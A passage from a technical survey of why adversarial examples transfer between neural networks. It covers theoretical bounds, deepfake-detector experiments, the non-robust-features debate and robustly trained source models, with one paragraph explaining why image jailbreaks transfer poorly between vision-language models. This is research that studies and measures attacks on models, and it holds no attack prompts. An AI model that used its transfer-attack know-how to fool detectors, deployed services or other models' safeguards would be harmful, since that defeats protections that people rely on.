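If the attack never fails on the source and neither model errs on unaltered inputs, the bound simplifies to

P ≥ [d_F − d_G − e · √(2 − 2cos_min)] / (e − d_G)

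With e = 1, d_F = 0.9, d_G = 0.3 and a smallest cosine of 0.98, at least 57% of attacks must transfer. If the smallest cosine is 0.82 instead, the guaranteed share drops to zero.

The example works only because the target is much easier to move than the source. Suppose instead that F and G are the same model, so every attack that succeeds on one succeeds on the other. The cosine is then 1, but d_F cannot exceed d_G, because d_F is a minimum and d_G a maximum over the same inputs. The bound is therefore zero or negative and guarantees nothing, even though transfer is certain.

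The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − eB(1 + √((1 + cos_max)/2)) − βe²]

and applies only if the denominator is positive. The square root here is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If two gradients are 90 degrees apart, no perturbation can lie within 45 degrees of both, except one exactly halfway between them, so it cannot follow both equally well. For untargeted attacks the upper bound has the same form, with ℓ_min taken over all wrong labels.

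Smoothness tightens both bounds because it limits the error of the linear approximation. For example, when ξ_F + ξ_G = 0.1, ℓ_min = 4, e = 1, B = 1.5 and the gradients are perpendicular everywhere, at most 8% of attacks transfer with β = 0.2 and at most 23% with β = 1. If the gradients point the same way somewhere, the limit is 12.5% with β = 0.2, and the bound gives no limit with β = 1.

In this example, making the gradients perpendicular lowers the limit only from 12.5% to 8%. Substituting the same model for F and G shows that the 12.5% limit also holds for a model attacked with its own gradients. Much of the bound's guarantee is therefore general resistance to attack, with only a small part specific to transfer.

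Real networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, violate the smoothness assumption. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) note in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the second derivatives of such a network's output scores are zero or undefined everywhere. The gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, so no finite β covers the whole input space. Networks with smoother units can have a finite β, but it has to hold for the worst input.

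A single input can also determine the other worst-case terms. One input with perpendicular gradients makes the square root in the lower bound 1.41. One ambiguous input, to which one model assigns the goal label with probability one half, reduces ℓ_min to at most 0.69 under the usual loss. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing which properties matter than for calculating a transfer rate.

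Theory does support the practical point that dissimilar gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two models can have class boundaries that nearly coincide but zigzag, so that their gradients are perpendicular nearly everywhere. *TRS* tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by training groups of models with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients. Under a white-box attack on the whole group with a budget of 0.01, the group classified 0.0% of images correctly. Adding a penalty on large gradients around each training image raised this to 50.5%. The test is indirect, because the second penalty also makes each model harder to attack by itself, as robust training can.

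*TRS* includes another guarantee, which uses no gradients and applies to tasks with two classes. It assumes that altered images are distributed almost like natural ones, with the probability of any event differing between the two distributions by at most ρ. If both models have an error rate of at most r on natural images, and the attack fails on the source with probability at most α, it fails on the target with probability at most α + 2r + ρ. The paper presents this bound as a reason to expect transfer in practice.

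This guarantee is vacuous for ordinary adversarial examples. If the altered images keep their correct labels, a model with error rate r misclassifies at most a fraction r + ρ of them. An attack that succeeds on the source with probability 1 − α therefore requires ρ to be at least 1 − α − r. The guarantee's upper bound on the attack's failure rate on the target is then at least 1 + r, so the attack could fail every time.

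### How many directions two models share

A gradient gives one direction of attack, but an image usually has many others. If several perpendicular directions all mislead a model, combinations of them often do too, and the directions together span an adversarial subspace. The more dimensions this subspace has, the more likely it is to overlap with another model's.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions from the gradient. The squares of a gradient's cosines with any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/a² of those directions can each have a cosine of at least a. For example, four directions can each have a cosine of 0.5, and 25 can each have 0.2. This limit, rounded down to a whole number, can be reached if the image has enough pixels.

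In the linear approximation, a perturbation of length e raises the loss by e · ‖g‖ times its cosine with the gradient g. If misclassification requires a rise of γ, each direction needs a cosine of at least γ / (e‖g‖). The number of usable perpendicular directions is then

k = (e‖g‖ / γ)²

rounded down. Since the γ that causes an error is usually unknown, they tried several values, built the directions for each and kept the set with the most successes on the source model. They then tested the same directions on the target model.

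In a test on MNIST handwritten digits with two fully connected networks of different depth, an average of 44.28 directions misled the source network with perturbations of length 5. Of these, 24.87 also misled the target, which is where the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from. Random perturbations of the same length within the source's subspace misled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%.

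The figure is much lower for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Between two such networks, only 15.18 directions misled the source and 2.24 transferred. The figure also depends on the budget, because doubling e quadruples k in the linear approximation. A perturbation of length 5 is large for these 784-pixel images, equivalent to a typical change of about 46/255 per pixel. The figure of 25 was measured on one pair of small networks at one budget, and it does not carry over to larger models.

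Transfer also depends on how the attacker finds the directions. Tramèr and colleagues also ran a search restricted to the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. It found 2.58 directions on average, of which only 0.45 transferred. Its best perturbation transferred 17% of the time, compared with 94% for the gradient-based method. Modeling the source network's shape more precisely evidently did not help the attack on the other network.

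Shared directions are easier to explain if the models' decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, lie close together. In the direction of an adversarial example, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original digit, and the boundaries of two undefended networks were 0.32 apart. An attack that goes about a fifth farther than needed to fool the source will therefore typically fool the target too. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries.

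### When the data make attacks transfer

Models trained on the same task may share weaknesses because those weaknesses come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for tasks with two classes, using a perturbation that needs no model. They averaged the images in each class and shifted every image towards the other class, along the difference between the two averages.

The theorem covers any classifier of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b. The map φ turns an image into a vector of features, w weights the features, b is a constant, and the sign of f gives the class. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. Let D be half the difference between the average feature vectors of the two classes, and Δ the cosine between w and D. The theorem has two conditions:

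- Δ must be much larger than the model's error rate. The model then relies substantially on the difference between the averages.
- The shift in pixels must produce mostly the corresponding shift in features. Write the change in features as uD + vD′, where D′ is perpendicular to D and has the same length, and let y be the class, +1 or −1. The average of −y·u must then be at least 1 + [(1 − Δ)/Δ] · (average of |v|).

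If both hold, the shifted images mislead the model with a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because that probability could be arbitrarily small. The second condition is slightly too lenient because the proof assumes the cosine between w and D′ is at most 1 − Δ, when it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). With Δ = 0.51, the factor before the average of |v| should be 1.69 instead of 0.96.

The accompanying experiment used the digits 3 and 7 and a shift of length 4. A linear model uses individual pixel values, and a quadratic model also uses the products of pairs of pixels.

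| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Meets the published second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the shift left three of the models at or below chance. The same approach worked on Android malware detectors. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a deep network's to 72%. These results are good evidence that a property of the data alone can make several kinds of model fail together.

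The convolutional network, the closest of the four to modern image models, does not satisfy the theorem's second condition. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, so the condition is sufficient for some transfer but not necessary. The theorem does not guarantee transfer for the patterns that most attacks compute from gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the broader idea that attacks must transfer between any two accurate models that are both vulnerable. They trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s, and gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between the two at rates above 60%. They then changed two pixels at the centre of each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

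The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model can use that product, but a linear model cannot, because neither pixel is informative alone. Both models remained accurate, but they were vulnerable to different changes. A standard gradient attack misled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels misled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred, and misleading both models required combining the two perturbations.

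The counterexample shows that two vulnerable models with the same inputs and task need not share adversarial examples, but it uses artificial data. Two networks trained on photographs may rely on many of the same features, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset separates models as clearly.

### Same function, different internal vectors

So far the attacker has altered the input. An attacker with access to a model's internals can instead add a perturbation to the vectors inside it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare the two kinds of attack using networks that give identical outputs. The first network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) of length H, meaning H entries, and computes its output as

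f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so its output is also w · φ(x).

If two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, an attack on the input transfers perfectly between them, but an attack on their internal vectors may not. Suppose the first network computes its output as the dot product of its internal vector with w, and the second multiplies its internal vector by a matrix Q before doing the same. Adding δ to the internal vector then changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If w is (3, 4) and δ is (0.06, 0.08), the first output rises by 0.5. If Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, Qδ is (−0.08, 0.06) and the second output does not change.

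This result is the gradient formula applied inside the network. The gradient of the output with respect to the internal vector is w in the first network and Qᵀw in the second. If Q is a rotation or reflection, the share of the effect that transfers is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. The formula is exact here because the last step is linear.

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The transferred share has an average of zero, and half the time it is negative, so that the attack pushes the second network's output the opposite way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

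√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, the vector length in several language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2% of the original effect. Quadrupling H to 16,384 only halves it, to 0.6%.

By the paper's own formula, the average magnitude of harm falls only as one over the square root of the dimension H, although one of the paper's headings describes the decline as exponential. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially. The probability that the transferred share is at least t in size is no more than 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 4,096, the chance of keeping at least 5% of the effect is at most about 1.2%, and the chance of keeping at least 10% is at most about three in a billion.

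Real networks violate both main assumptions. Separately trained models don't compute exactly the same function, so attacks on their inputs can fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models' internal vectors also aren't related by a random rotation. Models that share a starting point can have closely aligned internal vectors, in which case Q is close to the identity and internal attacks transfer well. Two VLMs with the same frozen encoder have identical vectors before the projector, so the random-rotation assumption doesn't hold there.

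Gupta and colleagues use the distinction to explain why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between VLMs, and they also test it in experiments. They argue that an image acts on the language model like an internal perturbation, because each VLM's projector places image vectors differently in the language model's input space. The mathematical model does not establish this. An image is an input to the whole VLM, so if two VLMs computed the same function from pixels to text, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, even if their internal vectors differed. The explanation holds only if the differences between projectors also change how the complete models respond to altered images.

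## Controlled experiments on architecture, pretraining and training data

Researchers can separate the possible causes of a low transfer rate by training their own models and varying one factor at a time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) does this with 60 models that all perform the same task.

### Sixty detectors from three ingredients

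A deepfake is an image or video of a person that software has generated or altered. A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels an image as authentic or manipulated. Mamede and colleagues trained one detector for every combination of three ingredients:

- Six backbones, or network designs. Three are convolutional networks (ResNet34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).
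- Two kinds of pretraining, the general training a network receives before it learns its final task. One was ImageNet classification and the other was face recognition.
- Five sets of manipulated images, containing swapped faces, faces driven by another person's expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types together.

All 60 detectors had the same authentic training images. Mamede and colleagues used two attacks on each detector to alter 2,000 manipulated test images, within a budget of 8/255, so that the detector would label them authentic. They then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 ordered source-target pairs per attack. The transfer rate for a pair is the share of manipulated images that the target caught before the attack and missed afterwards.

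One attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks for measuring robustness. The other, CW-EOT, is designed to push the image past the detector's threshold by a set margin, and at each step it averages its loss over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. Against the detectors they were crafted on, AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time on average and CW-EOT 99.96%, so weak attacks can't explain low transfer.

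### Matched comparisons

Simply comparing the average transfer rate of pairs that share a backbone with that of all other pairs would slightly understate the backbone's effect, because pairs that share a backbone are less likely to share pretraining or training data. Each target has nine possible sources with its own backbone, of which four (44%) share its pretraining and one (11%) shares its training data. Of the 50 sources with other backbones, 25 (50%) share its pretraining and ten (20%) share its training data.

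The distortion can be much larger. Nine of the 29 possible sources in a target's own architecture family (convolutional or transformer) have its exact backbone. Including them would raise the family effect under AutoAttack by roughly six points, from 3.73 points.

Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs only within strata, groups of pairs that match on everything else. For the backbone comparison, a stratum fixes the pretraining and training data of both source and target. One stratum, for example, contains every pair whose source had ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces, and whose target had face-recognition pretraining and learned from edited faces. It has 36 pairs, six with a shared backbone and 30 without. The overall contrast is the average difference across the H strata that contain both kinds of pair:

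contrast = (1/H) · Σ (mean rate of sharing pairs − mean rate of other pairs)

Each target has the same weight on both sides of this subtraction, so a target that is easy to mislead raises both means equally. For the same reason, using a separate clean-correct set for each target doesn't affect the difference.

The 3,540 rates aren't independent, because each detector appears in 118 pairs. To allow for this, Mamede and colleagues deleted one detector at a time, recalculated every contrast, and used the spread of the results to compute 95% intervals.

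### What mattered under each attack

The contrasts below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is the CW-EOT contrast minus the AutoAttack contrast.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 [18.88, 25.80] | 13.48 [9.71, 17.25] | −8.86 [−11.34, −6.37] |
| Pretraining | 9.39 [7.58, 11.20] | 21.25 [16.42, 26.09] | 11.86 [7.03, 16.70] |
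| Training data | 3.19 [1.68, 4.70] | 19.03 [14.60, 23.46] | 15.84 [11.92, 19.76] |
| Architecture family, backbones different | 3.73 [1.70, 5.77] | 7.12 [4.35, 9.88] | 3.39 [−0.34, 7.11] |

Sharing any of these factors raised transfer under both attacks, and all eight contrasts remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Sharing the exact backbone had the largest effect under AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining and training data had the largest effects under CW-EOT. Removing all detectors with any one backbone, or all those with any one training set, did not change this pattern.

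CW-EOT also transferred better overall, by 12.31 points [9.41, 15.21], which leaves more room for large differences in points. Under AutoAttack, the plain average was 12% for pairs with the same pretraining and 2% to 3% for the rest. Under CW-EOT, it was 27% to 33% for pairs with the same pretraining and 6% to 12% for the rest. Pretraining therefore matters more under CW-EOT when the gap is measured in points, but more under AutoAttack when it is measured as a ratio. The changes for backbone and training data hold on either scale.

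Mamede and colleagues suggest that sharing a backbone makes detectors sensitive to similar small changes in an image, while training on the same data leads different backbones to learn the same patterns. They propose that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other, but they did not measure gradients or internal vectors to check this. The two attacks also differ in their loss, safety margin and use of transformed copies, and the experiment does not vary these separately.

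The backbone contrast doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because in 40 of its 90 strata, detectors with the same backbone also have the same pretraining and so start their final training from the same weights. This affects the pretraining contrast less, because the backbones differ in 750 of its 870 strata, and detectors with different backbones can't share starting weights. Most of the pretraining contrast's effect must come from something else that goes with the pretraining, such as its images and objective. Training settings may also contribute, since the researchers tuned them separately for the face-recognition detectors.

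They also tested whether some groups of detectors make better sources than others. Each row below gives, in points, the mean transfer rate in the direction shown minus the rate in the reverse direction.

| Direction | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to convolutional | −2.30 [−4.48, −0.11] | 0.89 [−7.32, 9.10] |
| Face-recognition to ImageNet pretraining | 0.94 [−2.06, 3.94] | 5.96 [−1.25, 13.17] |
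| All manipulation types to a single type | 0.29 [−5.17, 5.76] | 0.81 [−14.92, 16.53] |

None of these differences is significant after correction for multiple tests, although several intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable effect. An individual backbone could still be an unusually good source. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that attacks made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best under every method. Examples often transferred from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, but much less often from Inception-v2 to VGG.

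### An average source and the best source

The average transfer rate over all sources other than the target itself was 7.21% under AutoAttack and 19.52% under CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also calculated a best-source rate, excluding every source that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images, and it was still 64.48%.

That figure is an upper bound for an attacker with one attempt, since it uses the best source and the better of the two attacks for each image. Each target had 30 or 40 eligible sources, so there were 60 or 80 altered versions of each image. The choice of source matters far more here than the choice of attack, because CW-EOT alone reached 62.59% (AutoAttack alone reached 29.71%).

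The gap between 19.52% and 64.48% means that different sources mislead a target on different images, so a low average is poor evidence that a detector is safe from transfer attacks. But the study has no noise baseline, so some of the 64.48% may be due to chance. Half of the eligible sources were also related to their targets through shared pretraining.

### From detecting fakes to other tasks

A detector that misclassifies a manipulated image can only label it authentic, so the experiment can't separate untargeted from targeted transfer, which differed sharply between ResNet-152 and VGG-16. It also can't show whether two models would make the same mistake when many are possible.

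The detectors were also much less reliable than a good ImageNet classifier. Their mean AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake image as more likely to be fake than a random authentic one, was 75.3% on a mixture of manipulation types and 62.6% on a different dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on one type of manipulation averaged 93.1% on that type, but three-quarters of the images used in the attacks were of other types. Many of the detectors' correct answers were probably correct by only a small margin, which makes them easy to overturn. This weakness affects the transfer rates more than the matched contrasts, which compare different sources on the same targets.

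The size of each contrast also depends on how different the alternatives are. ImageNet classification and face recognition are very different pretraining tasks, and two more similar tasks would presumably give a smaller contrast, so the 21.25-point figure shouldn't be applied to other models. The change in the ingredients' ranking between attacks is a more general result, because one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that the same ingredient always matters most.

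Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so no two detectors differ only in their random start. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tests transfer between two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different starting weights and with the images in a different order. Transfer depended on the attack there too, and the results suggested that attacks which most reliably fooled the source model might transfer least.

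### Shared and disjoint training images

The training-data comparison for deepfake detectors varies the type of manipulation, so it doesn't show whether transfer requires training on the same images. Under CW-EOT, adversarial examples transferred between detectors trained on all four types and those trained on edited faces alone at rates of only 13% to 14%, even though the larger training set contains every image in the smaller one. The rates between detectors trained on the larger set and those trained on each of the other three types were 24% to 34%.

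Models trained on different images can also share weaknesses. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. They learn similar weights, so the same changes mislead both. Deep networks can differ more. When Szegedy and colleagues trained two on separate halves of MNIST, there was little transfer at the original perturbation size.

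Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on datasets that shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images. Each network's training set was half the size of the full dataset. If the size had not been constant, networks with more overlap might also have been better trained. They also varied how many classes the two networks had in common, and averaged five runs of each combination.

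The correlations below show how consistently attack success rose with each kind of overlap.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

More shared images were associated with more transfer on three of the datasets, and the correlation was strong on the two with 100 classes. The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 is surprising because CIFAR-100 consists of very similar pictures. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for it, but it may be partly due to chance. Even with 25 combinations of shared images and classes, a correlation at least this strong would appear between unrelated quantities about 3% of the time, and the table contains eight correlations.

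The percentages of shared images apply only to the classes that both networks learned. If two CIFAR-100 networks learn 50 classes each and have two in common, "100% shared" means that they share 4% of their training images. Each correlation combines such pairs with pairs that share all their training images.

The attack was very strong, with a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The experiment measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, so errors caused by damage to the image also count. These errors would raise the success rate at every level of overlap and could obscure the effect of the training images.

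Richards and colleagues then changed the attack so that it randomly ignored some of the source's classes at each step. This kept it from relying on classes the target might not have. With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference, and success rose steadily with the proportion of images in common on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. As with the deepfake detectors, the effect of the training data depends on the attack.

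Two datasets can be similar without sharing any images, as with two disjoint halves of MNIST, which come from the same source. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested whether attacks on models that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors transfer between people, sensor positions on the body and datasets. Untargeted attacks mostly transferred well, but transfer fell sharply as the source and target data became less alike.

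### Features that only models use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known explanation of transfer, which builds on the idea that models' shared weaknesses come from the data.

For a task with two classes, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With the class y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. If y · f(x) averages 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.2, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, so the feature now indicates the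 wrong class on average. They call a feature like this second one useful but non-robust.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Networks trained on similar data should therefore learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network should also cause errors in the others.

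To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels matched only the perturbations. For each training image, they chose a different class as the target, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that class, and stored the altered image with the target label. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, might be labeled "horse". People would consider nearly every label in the second version wrong.

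They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random goal labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed goal labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is more impressive than a comparison with the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10 suggests, because a network that had learned from the visible content would label every dog a horse and score close to zero. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

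In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-goal set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 misled normally trained networks of each architecture. Transfer attacks more often misled the architectures that scored better on real images after learning from the perturbations.

An architecture that readily learns ResNet-50's faint patterns presumably also learns them from ordinary data, and is then vulnerable when an attacker manipulates them. The experiment supports this because transfer was predicted from a measurement that involves no attack on the target. But it has only five data points, all with the same source architecture. Another property of the architectures, such as a general sensitivity to fine detail, could produce the same relationship.

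A sharper test would compare the wrong labels the models give. If two networks associate a perturbation with the same class, they should tend to give the same wrong label. An untargeted transfer rate does not record whether the labels match.

### Objections to the shared-features explanation

Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that raises two difficulties. First, when goal labels are random, a perturbation can carry a little of the visible content of the goal class, and a network can get a small part of its accuracy from that content. Using fixed goal labels largely avoids this problem, because the visible content then points to the wrong label. Second, the formal definition would also admit artificial features made by combining a robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks trained on such combinations would not do well on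 real images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They used images built to contain only the features of a standard supervised network, which learns from labels. They then trained new networks on these images without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

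Li and colleagues also tested transfer between the networks directly. Attacks transferred well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3, all trained on labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues infer that the training method matters much more than architecture.

This limits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. Models can share a shortcut whether or not it counts as a real feature, and transfer was high among the networks for which the shortcut worked. The result fits the large effect of shared pretraining on CW-EOT, but it fits less well with AutoAttack's results on the deepfake detectors, where the exact backbone mattered more than pretraining. The comparison between methods is also only partly controlled, because some methods used different architectures. Comparing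 the two ResNet-50s avoids this problem.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples designed not to transfer. Networks trained on them learned almost nothing about real images. Ilyas and colleagues see this result as support for their explanation, since the perturbations that don't transfer also lack useful patterns. But it also shows that an image can mislead a network without using any shared feature.

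### Adversarial examples that fool one network only

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, along with four more copies that differed only in their random start, and attacked the first network with targeted PGD. For every successful attack, they calculated

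score = (distance between the copies' average outputs for the original and altered image) / (typical distance for two ordinary images of those classes)

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means the alteration changed the copies' predictions as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would. A score near 0 means their predictions hardly changed, so the attack exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights.

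The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

| Budget | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget were therefore close to being bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 were. This helps explain why small perturbations transfer poorly, since more of them exploit a flaw that no other network has. SAM roughly halved the share of bugs at the smaller budgets but did not change the smallest perturbation needed to manipulate the features that the copies shared. That perturbation averaged 0.013, or about 3/255, with or without SAM.

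The score is partly circular as an explanation of transfer because it defines the use of shared features by how other networks respond. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence of a difference. They repeated the training experiments on CIFAR-10 and obtained accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. With perturbations designed not to transfer, as in Nakkiran's work, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance.

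They also applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original label. This is good evidence that the two extremes work differently, though Crawford and colleagues expect most adversarial examples to lie between them.

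All the copies in this experiment had the same architecture and training data. A high score therefore shows that a weakness survives retraining, but not that a different architecture would share it. Average transfer between the deepfake detectors was low at a budget of 8/255, which suggests that many such weaknesses are not shared that widely. The comparison is only suggestive, because CIFAR-10 images are far smaller and the same budget affects them differently.

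*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks made on robustly trained networks transfer well to standard classifiers of other architectures. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues implies that they should transfer poorly, because it attributes transfer mainly to non-robust features, which robust training discourages a network from using. The 2021 paper proposes that different networks are more likely to share robust features than non-robust ones.

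## Controlled experiments on robust training

In robust training, a network learns to correctly label training images that an attack has just altered to cause misclassification. The training budget limits how much the attack can alter each image, and a larger training budget makes the network more robust. This budget is separate from the perturbation budget that an attacker later uses against the trained network.

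If networks share robust features more than fragile ones, robustly trained sources should make adversarial examples that transfer well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a small amount of robust training often works best. They used ResNet-50s trained with different perturbation budgets to make targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The training budgets instead limit the length of the whole perturbation, and they are very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a length of 1 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.7/255 per pixel value.

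| Target model | Ordinary source | Source with training budget 0.1 | Source with training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For every convolutional target, transfer peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source doesn't use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks made on it don't alter those patterns. When the targets were themselves robustly trained, with a budget of 3, examples from ordinary sources did not transfer, and success kept rising as the source became more robust. All the sources were ResNet-50s, so the peak may fall elsewhere for other architectures.

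### Why transfer rises and then falls

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak by the source model's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's, both of which appear in the bounds on transfer. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature σ of the loss around an image, averaged over images, and similarity by the average cosine between the two models' gradients.

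Robust training makes a network smoother because its loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest rise that an attack can cause. Where the ordinary loss is at a minimum, its gradient is zero and only curvature can raise it. For a training budget ε, the rise is then about

½ · σ · ε²

Training that reduces this rise also reduces σ, and the pressure to reduce σ grows with the square of the perturbation budget. A smoother source model's gradient changes less as the attack moves away from the original image.

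Robust training also makes the source's gradients less aligned with those of ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the altered training images, which differ from natural ones, so the source in effect learns from a different dataset. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. The average cosine between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10, was 0.141. Blanking out part of each of the ResNet's training images lowered it to 0.103, and pasting pieces of different images together, with their labels mixed to match, lowered it to 0.036. Robust training with a budget of 0.01 lowered it only to 0.139. These results support the idea that changing the training data can reduce alignment, but they don't establish that unnatural images cause the reduction under stronger robust training.

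As the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while similarity keeps falling, so transfer should rise and then fall. Zhang and colleagues observed this with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On Alibaba Cloud's image-recognition service, untargeted attacks at 8/255 succeeded 18.6% of the time when crafted on an ordinary source model, 35.0% on one with a training budget of 1, and 15.6% on one with a budget of 5. At 16/255, the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the source with a budget of 5 did better than the ordinary one at this larger perturbation size.

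The benefit of a robust source also depends on the attack's budget. The rates below are averages over four ordinary ImageNette classifiers. The last column is for a source trained without adversarial examples, using SAM and a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs react to pixel changes.

| Attack | Ordinary source | Robustly trained source | SAM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 33.0% |
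| Untargeted, 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 33.3% | 89.1% | 88.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain at 4/255 was smaller still, from 55.2% to 57.0%, and transfer to DenseNet-121 fell from 70.7% to 65.3%.

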